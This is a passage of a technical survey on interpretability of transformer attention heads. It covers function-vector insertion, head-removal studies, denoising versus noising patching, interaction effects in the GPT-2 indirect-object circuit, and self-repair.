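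$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

As a control, Melander and colleagues regrouped the same dimensions at random into twelve artificial heads. The real heads' contributions were only slightly sparser than those of the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation between images. The contributions of individual dimensions were much sparser. They conclude that the heads are "minimally specialized", with the dimensions that matter scattered across them.

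The study compared heads only within a layer, so a few layers could still account for most of the effect. It also covered only one model and used gradients instead of patching. Still, an AIE study could usefully add its control by patching random groups of dimensions from a layer. If the resulting scores were as uneven as those from patching the layer's heads, the ranking would be little evidence about heads as units.

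Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell as a list of genes ranked by activity, seems at first to be a more dramatic counterexample. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. The outcome was how well the model's attention predicted which genes change when a given gene is suppressed, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

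| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

Removing top-ranked heads never caused a statistically significant drop, but removing random heads did. Kendiukhov interprets this as distributed redundancy, meaning the relevant computation is spread across the network and no small set of heads is essential.

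The result is weaker than it looks because the ranking reflects what a head attends to, not its causal effect, so a poor choice of heads would also explain it. The baseline of 0.704 is the figure Kendiukhov reports for the attention in layer 13. If the test reads its predictions from that layer, removing heads in later layers can't affect them, and attention matches known gene links best in the late layers. That would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged, and why removing random heads, some of them in early layers, lowered it more. The ranking did find heads that influence the model's own output, since removing top-ranked heads changed that output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random ones.

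The better counterexamples are therefore the comprehension tasks and the vision transformer, where the evidence is scattered across a passage or an image. In a few-shot list of capitals, the relevant information sits at a few predictable positions and has to reach one token, so a head that can find those positions can be useful in many tasks. When the evidence is scattered, there is less reason to expect one head to account for most of the effect. No one has tested this explanation directly, for example by varying how widely a prompt spreads the same information. Until someone does, a figure such as 2% of heads describes only short recall tasks in particular language models and needs to be measured again for a new task or architecture.

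## What happens when the top-ranked heads are inserted or removed

The AIE comes from patching one head at a time, so it doesn't measure the combined effect of a set of heads, which can duplicate, support or oppose one another. In Wang's test of Pythia-410M on one of the two families of labelling rules, setting the heads that support the right label to zero lowered that label's average lead by 0.248 nats, and setting the suppressors to zero raised it by 0.288. Setting the whole selected set to zero changed the lead by only 0.002 nats, so this test alone would have made the heads look irrelevant to the task.

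A list of top AIE heads leaves out the suppressors and so avoids this cancellation, but the heads' joint effect still has to be tested separately. To test whether the set is enough, researchers insert the heads' outputs into a prompt that doesn't show the task and see whether the model performs it. They also disable the heads on a prompt that does show the task, and if the model then fails, the set is needed. A set can be enough without being needed, for instance when spare heads carry the same signal and make up for the ones removed.

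### Inserting a function vector

Todd and colleagues inserted the top heads as a single function vector $v_t$, the sum of their mean outputs on task $t$, which they added to the residual stream at the last token:

$$h_k' = h_k + v_t.$$

$h_k$ is the residual stream after layer $k$. The chosen layer is about a third of the way through each model, such as layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals.

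| Model | Query only | Query plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples. A score of 57.5% therefore means the vector restores more than half of what the examples achieve. Including the other queries made little difference. On 34 further tasks, the vector brought accuracy on queries without examples to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

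Accuracy depends heavily on which heads are used. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports accuracy between 0% and 1% for vectors built from ten random heads in GPT-J.

Todd and colleagues also compared the function vector with the average of the whole residual stream at one layer. In GPT-J, adding this layer average to a bare query gave 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. Part of the gap may arise because six of the ten heads are in layer 11 or later, so an average taken at layer 9 contains nothing from them. On antonyms, an average taken at layer 12 reached 24.3%, about half the function vector's score on that task.

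The function vector depends on the rest of the model. It works best when added in the early and middle layers and has almost no effect in the last third. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy drops sharply when the vector is added after layer 48. If the vector simply made certain words more likely, it should work at least as well near the output. The top heads are therefore enough to start the task, but later layers must help carry it out.

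Todd and colleagues also converted each function vector directly into word probabilities. The vector for capitals favours words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then constructed new vectors that gave the same top 100 words nearly the same probabilities. On capitals the substitute reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, but on antonyms it reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Favouring the right kind of word accounts for much of the original vector's performance on capitals but little of it on antonyms.

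The average also hides weak results on some tasks. In the same comparison, the original vector reached only 19.7% on past tenses. In GPT-J, it had little effect on finding synonyms, naming an athlete's sport, judging sentiment or changing a word's first letter to lower case. All these tasks passed the filter for the AIE, so the model can do them from examples. A high average score across tasks does not guarantee that the selected heads are enough for each task.

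The prompt's layout matters less. Todd and colleagues took vectors from prompts in their standard question-and-answer format and inserted them into prompts in 20 other formats, and average accuracy on bare queries rose from 6.2% to 40.0%. In ordinary sentences such as 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the right antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the insertion with the top 2% of heads in each of their twelve models. They added the vectors to prompts with shuffled answers, an easier test than a bare query. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B. They suggest its narrow heads may be the reason.

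### Insertion in up to 36 models

Todd and colleagues tested a handful of models, and the method turned out to be much less reliable in others. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in *Steering off Course* (2025). Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. They measured accuracy on bare queries as a share of the same model's accuracy with five examples.

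They first used settings close to those of Todd and colleagues, with up to 16 heads in smaller models and up to 64 in larger ones. They then tried head counts from 2 to 1,024 and scaled the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64. In both cases they tried every layer and kept the best result. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached each level.

| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Standard settings | After the search |
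|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% of combinations | 76% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% |
| At least 100% | 12% | 28% |

Even in the second column, about a quarter of the combinations had no setting that recovered half of the accuracy that five examples give. Some of the best scores will also be inflated by luck. A model with 32 layers has up to 2,048 settings of layer, head count and strength, and Da Silva and colleagues report the best one on a test set of only 50 word pairs.

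The number of heads needed varied too. Antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation into English generally worked best with few heads, while translation from English worked better with 64 or 128. But on capitals, Mistral-v0.3 7B showed no benefit until the vector included 128 heads, an eighth of the model's total, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half the total. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a task always depends on just a few heads.

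This is a reasonable reading for Mistral, but a failed insertion is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the heads may carry the task well even if their summed output is too weak or enters at a layer where the model can't use it. When the researchers changed the head count and strength, the share of combinations that reached 90% rose from 20% to 52%, so many of the initial failures came from the settings. The results still undermine any claim that ten heads, or 2% of heads, are enough in language models generally.

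### A rival ranking with different heads

Passing the insertion test doesn't make the top AIE heads special if other heads can produce the same behaviour. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tests a ranking that involves no patching. Each head's score is the difference between its mean output on a task and the output predicted from its average attention in ordinary text, so the score doesn't depend on the right answer.

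For each of six tasks, the researchers selected ten of Gemma-2 2B's 208 heads by AIE and ten by the mean-field ranking. The two lists shared only two or three heads. The AIE heads were mostly in layers 12 to 15 and the mean-field heads in layers 6 to 9. For each list, the researchers built one vector from the heads' mean outputs, as Todd and colleagues had done, and another from the differences used in the mean-field ranking. The table gives accuracy on 120 bare queries per task.

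| Task | AIE heads, outputs | AIE heads, differences | Mean-field heads, outputs | Mean-field heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country's language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country's currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English–French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither ranking is better overall. The AIE heads have some success on capitals and currencies, where the mean-field heads fail completely, but the mean-field heads do much better on translation. The AIE may be at a disadvantage because it was computed from only ten corrupted prompts per task. For antonyms, the model already gave the right answer an average probability of 0.35 on those prompts, which made the ranking noisier.

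The first two columns also show how much accuracy depends on the way the vector is constructed. With the same AIE heads, subtracting the predicted output raised accuracy from 57% to 82% on antonyms and from 7% to 38% on currencies. Some of the failures that Da Silva and colleagues found could come from adding up raw outputs, which include what the heads output regardless of the text.

The two methods agreed more closely in GPT-J. The mean-field ranking included seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads on antonyms, five on capitals and four on past tenses. With mean outputs, the two sets reached 84% and 86% on antonyms, 76% each on capitals, and 97% and 100% on past tenses. These differences are small enough to be chance. On past tenses, the two sets did about equally well despite sharing only four heads, so the ten heads with the highest AIE are not the only ones that are enough for that task.

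These tests show what the heads can do when amplified, which may differ from what they do normally. The researchers doubled every vector in GPT-J, and in a further test on Gemma they multiplied each head's vector by ten and added it at the head's own layer. The AIE measures a head's effect at its usual strength, and a head with a small effect at that strength could have a large one when amplified. The two rankings may therefore disagree without either being wrong. Finding out which set of heads the model relies on would require removing each set, which the researchers did not do.

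The mean-field ranking takes less compute. It uses one forward pass per example prompt instead of a separate pass for every head, plus a single analysis of ordinary text that serves every task.

### Removing FV heads and induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt ran the broadest removal test, on twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by AIE on 26 tasks and removed the top 1% to 20% by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. They measured accuracy on 19 other tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. As controls, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads and of heads with the highest induction scores.

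Removing the top AIE heads (the FV heads) did the most damage, and the gap in damage between them and induction heads was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads, and as more heads were removed, the damage approached that from removing FV heads. This could mean that both kinds of head matter, or that the two sets share many heads, since FV heads also tend to have high induction scores.

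To separate these explanations, Yin and Steinhardt used a method they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by AIE and removed the next-ranked induction heads instead. When they removed FV heads, they likewise skipped any in the top 2% by induction score. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, this protects about 20 heads of the other kind.

With this control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. Most of the earlier damage from removing induction heads therefore came from heads that were also strong FV heads. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

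Exclusion protects only the heads at the very top of the other ranking, so a head just below the top 2% by AIE could still be removed as an induction head. This would make induction heads look more important than they are, so the small effect of removing induction heads is more convincing. The conclusion also held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head.

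Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion about induction heads, largely because they used a different measure of in-context learning. This measure, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference, captures how much better a model predicts text further into a document:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

where $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average prediction losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. Yin and Steinhardt measured it on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing FV heads did, although this gap shrank as models grew. The same heads can therefore be dispensable for learning a task from ten examples but useful for predicting a long document.

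The difference between the losses at two token positions can also stay the same when the model gets worse. Suppose removing some heads raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 at the 50th token and from 2.6 to 3.1 at the 500th. The difference is still 0.4, though the model is worse at both positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by plotting the rise in loss at each position. It applies the same exclusion control to models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters.

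### How many heads it takes to break a task

Pinier and colleagues removed heads one after another in order of AIE until none were left, which shows how quickly a model loses an ability as well as whether it does. They removed each head by setting its output to zero, and tested the model on a four-option multiple-choice version of the pattern-completion task.

Removing the 125 top-ranked heads, or 2.44% of the total, lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among the four options. With 800 heads removed, about 16% of the total, accuracy was zero. It could fall below 25% because the model had to rank the right answer above every other word in its vocabulary, not just the other three options. Some of the drop may therefore come from damage to the model's ability to answer in the expected format.

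This result supports the view that a few heads matter most, but the average over 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters is less tidy. Pinier and colleagues compared ranked removal with five random orders and measured the excess loss:

$$\text{excess}(x) = \text{accuracy after random removal}(x) - \text{accuracy after ranked removal}(x),$$

where $x$ is the share of heads removed. The excess peaked at 42.6 percentage points, with 12.5% of heads removed. The two other rankings in their main comparison, by similarity to brain activity and by representation of the abstract pattern, had peaks less than half as high.

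The models answered about 63% of the questions correctly on average before any removal. Removing the top-ranked heads left their accuracy 42.6 points lower than removing random heads did. Assuming that random removal doesn't improve accuracy, the models answered at most about 20% correctly after ranked removal, and at least 42.6% after losing a random eighth of their heads. The AIE is clearly good at finding heads that these models need.

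But 12.5% is not a few heads. In Llama-3.1-70B it would be 640, about six times the conventional 2%. The position of the peak is informative because it depends on what the lower-ranked heads do, as these invented figures show:

| Heads removed | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy if only the top 2% matter | Excess | Accuracy if the next heads matter too | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | 5% | 63 | 45% | 23 |
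| 12.5% | 55% | 5% | 50 | 12% | 43 |
| 20% | 45% | 5% | 40 | 10% | 35 |

The extra damage from ranked removal, compared with random removal, peaked at 12.5% of heads, which means the models still depended on some heads below the usual 2% cutoff. On average, removing the heads ranked between 2% and 12.5% did at least as much further damage as removing the same number at random. If only the top 2% mattered, ranked removal would do all its damage within that first 2%, and the excess would then shrink as random removal began to hit the same heads.

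Pinier and colleagues took the 12.5% peak from the average curve, so it need not match the peak of any single model or show how many heads a model needs. If half the models collapsed after losing 3% of their heads and the rest after losing 20%, the average could peak somewhere in between. The peak also depends on how fast random removal does damage, which doesn't depend on the ranking. A more direct figure would be the share of heads that must be removed in rank order to halve each model's accuracy. In Llama-3.1-70B, that share is at most 2.44%.

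Pinier and colleagues probably increased the damage by setting each removed head's output to zero at every token, although the AIE measures a head's effect only at the last one. This also disrupted whatever the heads did while the model processed the examples, along with any constant signal that later layers depend on. The random sets had the same number of heads but not the same spread across layers, so part of the extra damage from removing top-ranked heads could come from removing many heads in the layers where they cluster. Drawing the random heads from those layers would show how much.

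## Effects that depend on several heads at once

Removing a head from a working model and inserting its output into a failing one can lead to opposite conclusions about how much that head matters. An AIE measures the effect of insertion, where one head gets its clean output while the rest of the model still works from the corrupted prompt. If the head only helps when another head also carries the right signal, inserting its output alone changes nothing and its score is near zero, even though the model may be unable to do the task without it.

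### Denoising and noising

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and tests whether the clean one is necessary for the behaviour. An AIE is a denoising score, while removal experiments are closer to noising.

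Their simplest example has two components, A and B, that both feed a third, C. In an AND arrangement, C gives the right answer only if A and B both carry the right signal. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough. Suppose the output is 1 when C gives the right answer, as in the clean run, and 0 when it doesn't, as in the corrupted run. The table shows how much each patch changes the output.

| Arrangement | Denoise A | Denoise A and B | Noise A | Noise A and B |
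|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| OR | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The results for B alone are the same as for A alone. In the AND arrangement, denoising either component alone does not restore the answer, but denoising both does. In the OR arrangement, noising either component alone leaves the answer intact, but noising both destroys it. An AIE ranking, which denoises one head at a time, would therefore miss two heads that work as an AND and detect two that work as an OR. A ranking based on removing one head at a time would do the reverse.

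Both arrangements occur in real transformers. A later head and the earlier head it depends on behave like an AND, and several heads that do the same job behave like an OR.

The AND case also explains why a high score can belong to the last step of a longer process. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer, because that output was computed from both words in the clean run. Denoising therefore identifies only the neuron, while noising identifies the neuron, the head and both words. A head with a high AIE may likewise depend on earlier heads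 whose own scores are near zero.

### Splitting a patching effect in two

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived exactly how the two directions differ. Patching a head changes that head's contribution to the residual stream but not the contributions from earlier layers or from other heads in the same layer. Later layers then respond to the patched and unpatched contributions together.

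Write $Y_{rh}$ for the model's output. The first index is 1 if the rest of the stream comes from the clean prompt and 0 if it comes from the corrupted one, and the second index does the same for the head. The clean run then gives $Y_{11}$, the corrupted run $Y_{00}$, the denoising patch $Y_{01}$ and the noising patch $Y_{10}$. The effects of the two patches are

$$\text{pure effect} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}, \qquad \text{noising effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}.$$

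The pure effect, in full the "pure indirect effect", is what denoising measures. Subtracting it from the noising effect leaves the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

The noising effect equals the pure effect plus the interaction, which is the extra amount the head contributes when the rest of the model is also clean. The interaction is positive if the clean context increases the head's contribution and negative if the context reduces it.

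Suppose a hypothetical model has output $Y = A + B + AB$, where $A$ is one head's signal and $B$ is the signal in the rest of the stream. Both signals are 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one.

| Run | $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising the head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising the head | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The pure effect is 1 − 0 = 1, the noising effect is 3 − 1 = 2, and the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The clean run scores 3 higher than the corrupted run. The head alone adds 1, the rest of the stream alone adds 1, and the remaining 1 appears only when both are present. A pure AND, $Y = AB$, has a pure effect of 0 and an interaction of 1. A pure OR, $Y = A + B - AB$, has a pure effect of 1 and an interaction of −1, which sum to a noising effect of 0.

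Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_h$ be the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, $\delta_r$ the same difference for the rest of the stream, and $\Psi$ the function by which later layers turn the stream into the output. Then

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_h^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_r, \qquad |\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_h\|\,\|\delta_r\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|.$$

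$\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the curvature) of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the later layers respond linearly across that region, the curvature is zero and so is the interaction. In the example, the curvature that links $A$ and $B$ is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is the change in $A$ times the change in $B$. If each signal changed by only 0.1, the pure effect would be 0.1 and the interaction 0.01. Bringing the two prompts closer together therefore shrinks the interaction faster than the pure effect.

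The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. In causal mediation analysis, Judea Pearl defined it as the effect of changing the mediator while everything else stays at its baseline. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this the pure effect and use "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect. Vig and colleagues follow Pearl, so their natural indirect effects are pure effects in the newer terminology.

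An AIE is closest to an average pure effect, but the decomposition applies to it only approximately. Computing an AIE involves replacing the head's output with its mean over many clean prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that replacing an activation with a mean defines neither a pure effect nor an interaction, because the mean comes from neither of the two runs. One check would be to patch the mean into the clean run too. If the output barely changes, the mean is a good substitute for the head's own clean output.

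Heads can also interact because the AIE measures changes in probability. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01 and two heads each add 2 to its logit, regardless of what the other does. Denoising either head alone raises the probability by 0.06, but denoising both raises it by 0.35, almost three times the sum of the separate effects. The whole discrepancy comes from the softmax, since the effects on the logit are additive.

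### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching to rank all attention heads by average pure effect and again by average noising effect. For GPT-2 small, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings ranged from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

| Task | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
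| Indirect object | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| A later year | The last two digits of the first year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | All the names | 0.509 |

The correlation was even lower in larger models on the last two tasks, falling to 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the later-year task in GPT-2 XL.

The researchers conclude that the rankings agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar in meaning. This fits their bound, but the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the rankings will match. The agreement, gender and year tasks each change one word or number, yet their correlations are 0.996, 0.603 and 0.513. The bound depends on how far the activations move and how sharply the later layers' output curves between the clean and corrupted activations.

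The bound also raises a problem for benchmarks. Researchers often test methods for finding important components on transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, because the important components are known in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. A method that ranks components one at a time could therefore do well on these models but badly on a trained one.

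A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, so some of the disagreement could come from the order of heads with scores near zero. But the top heads also differ in the one case where Vaidvanathan and colleagues list scores for each head, the indirect-object task with new names. Only four of the ten heads with the largest pure effects are also among the ten with the largest noising effects.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

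This task is useful for studying the disagreement because researchers already know what many of the heads do. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small solves the task. In their example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads that together find the name that occurs only once.

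The process starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred, and where. Induction heads produce the same signal but rely on previous-token heads, which copy information about the first "John" to the word after it. At the last token, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to make the name movers attend less to "John". The three name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found only after disabling the three main ones.

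Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all these heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the structure of the clean one but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The table shows results for some of them, in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
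| 9.9 (L9H9) | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.024 (128) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
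| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 has by far the largest pure effect, but most of it disappears when the rest of the model is clean. For head 9.6, the interaction is larger than the pure effect, so it is the second most helpful head by denoising but the third most harmful by noising. Head 8.6 moves in the opposite direction, from rank 133 by denoising to rank 1 by noising.

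The corrupted prompt explains most of this pattern. Inserting a name mover's clean output brings in the name "Mary", which directly improves the answer. A duplicate-token head's clean output carries only a signal that a name occurred twice. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even if the signal reached the name movers, they would have no "Mary" to copy. The duplicate-token head therefore scores zero, although corrupting it in a working model lowers performance by more than half a logit.

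Each ranking places a different group of heads too low. The circuit's nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are all in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by pure effect. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

Under the stricter, conventional cutoff of 2%, which keeps three of the 144 heads, the two lists have no heads in common. The top three by pure effect are the name movers, and the top three by noising effect are two S-inhibition heads and an induction head. A researcher with only one of these lists would have an accurate but very incomplete account of how the model does the task. Computing the second list takes about as many patched runs as the first.

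Noising can still miss the early heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of replacing all the names, the interactions largely vanished, and none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so swapping changes much less for the heads that detect repetition.

### Which heads a head depends on

A head's interaction score covers the whole of the rest of the model and doesn't identify the other heads involved. To find them, Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised heads in pairs and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. For two heads A and B,

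$$E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B),$$

where $E$ is a noising effect and $X$ is the cross-interaction. It equals the change in A's effect once B is already corrupted. A negative value means that A matters less without B, as in a chain where B passes on A's signal. A positive value means that A matters more without B, as when the two can stand in for each other.

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had a negative cross-interaction. The strongest was −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Corrupting head 5.5 lowers the logit difference by 1.08 in the intact model, but by 0.58 when head 8.6 is already corrupted. This confirms the chain that Wang and colleagues described, in which the S-inhibition heads pass on the signal from the earlier heads.

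The same calculation works for large groups. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone. So the other 118 heads push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when it is corrupted. A single score for any of those heads would have to average over these two effects or, like an AIE, measure only one of them.

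### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. Other heads had begun to write the right name to the output, and the researchers labelled the eight with the largest direct effects as backup name movers. They suggest that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, may have made the model robust to such losses, but they did not test this.

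Heads labeled as backups behave quite differently from one another. Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted the main name movers and found that the effects of three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers barely changed. Other backup heads did respond. The noising effect of head 10.2 rose from +0.05 to +0.31, and that of head 11.2 rose from −0.36 to +0.24, which means head 11.2 hurt the answer in the intact model but helped it after the corruption.

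The biggest change was in negative name mover 10.7, which is outside the backup group. It lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model and raises it by 0.27 when the name movers are corrupted, a change of 1.52. The changes in all eight backup heads add up to about 1.06. These figures can't be summed into a total because the heads also affect one another, but they suggest that much of the repair comes from 10.7 no longer lowering the logit difference, rather than from backup heads taking over.

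Self-repair makes a head look less important in a removal test than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found that other components made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 logits would lower the logit by only 0.6, and a head that adds 0.8 and has no backup would rank above it. The compensation is usually incomplete, so removing a strong head still tends to have a measurable effect.

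An AIE partly avoids this problem because it never removes a head from a working model. But the inserted output still affects later layers. If a name mover's output makes "Mary" more likely and also causes a later suppressor to make "Mary" less likely, the name mover's score is its own contribution minus that suppression.

Self-repair also makes it hard to know when a list of heads is complete. When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their 26-head circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. In a harder test, they removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared what was left. If the circuit contained everything the model relies on, the two should decline together. They did so for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads, but a step-by-step search for the worst case found sets that left the two 3.09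 logits apart, or 87% of the original difference. The full model could still use heads outside the circuit that the researchers had not identified, even though they had traced the task by hand.

### Why single-head effects nearly added up in one study

For more than two heads, the joint effect includes a term for every pair, every group of three, and so on. Ten heads have 1,013 such terms. Single-head scores predict the joint effect only if these terms are small or cancel out.

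In the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues, interactions between heads were small, since the single-head effects summed to nearly the joint effect of all heads. The researchers also compared patching each head under the original pronoun with patching it under the changed one, which amounts to comparing denoising with noising. A straight line fitted to the two effects had a slope of 1.04 but explained only 78% of the variation.

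Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. Changing "she" to "he" changes nothing else in the sentence, so both differences in their bound should be small. Their measurements support this only moderately, since the rank correlation for gender bias was 0.603, well below those for subject–verb agreement and swapped names. Two features of the original study probably helped. It patched only attention weights, which is a smaller intervention than replacing a head's whole output. The total effect in GPT-2 small was also modest, a 25% change in the ratio of two probabilities, and most curves look nearly straight over such a short range.

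Neurons behaved very differently in the same study. In GPT-2 small, patching all neurons together changed the probability ratio by a factor of more than 100, an effect of 112.3 on the study's scale, while the single-neuron effects added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another.

Some of that gap may come from measuring the effect as a ratio. A ratio of probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. An effect of 112.3 corresponds to a logit difference of about 4.7. If thousands of neurons each contributed a tiny, independent part of that difference, their separate effects on the ratio would sum to about 4.7, while their joint effect would still be 112.3. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts, but a sum of 4.0 is close to what independent neurons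 would produce.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, directly measured the effects of patching pairs of heads on the same kind of gender-bias sentences. In three layers of GPT-2 small, the effect of patching two heads together differed from the sum of their separate effects by at most about 0.005, which is small compared with the effect of roughly 0.11 from patching the best tenth of the heads. Head effects therefore seem nearly additive on this task, but the indirect-object results show that this can't be assumed for other tasks.

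### Searching for sets of heads

If heads interact, the ten heads with the largest individual effects may not form the best set of ten. Even GPT-2 small has about 770 trillion sets of ten heads, too many to test. Vig and colleagues used a greedy search, which adds one head at a time and evaluates each candidate together with the heads already chosen. Picking ten of the model's 144 heads this way takes 1,395 patched runs per prompt.

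Greedy search can still miss an AND, where an effect requires both head A and head B. If neither head has any effect alone, the search won't add either one first, so it won't find their joint effect.

Yan and colleagues replace this search with a continuous one. They give every head $i$ a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its ordinary output with its output from the other prompt. They then adjust all the dials at once by gradient descent to minimise

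$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1\sum_i m_i + \lambda_2\sum_i m_i(1-m_i),$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the effect of the patch on the gender-bias ratio. The first penalty keeps the number of patched heads low. The second is zero when a dial is at 0 or 1 and largest halfway between, so it pushes each head either in or out. The researchers increase both penalties during the search and stop when few enough dials remain above 0.5. Because all the heads change together, two that work only in combination can both receive a useful gradient once their dials have begun to rise.

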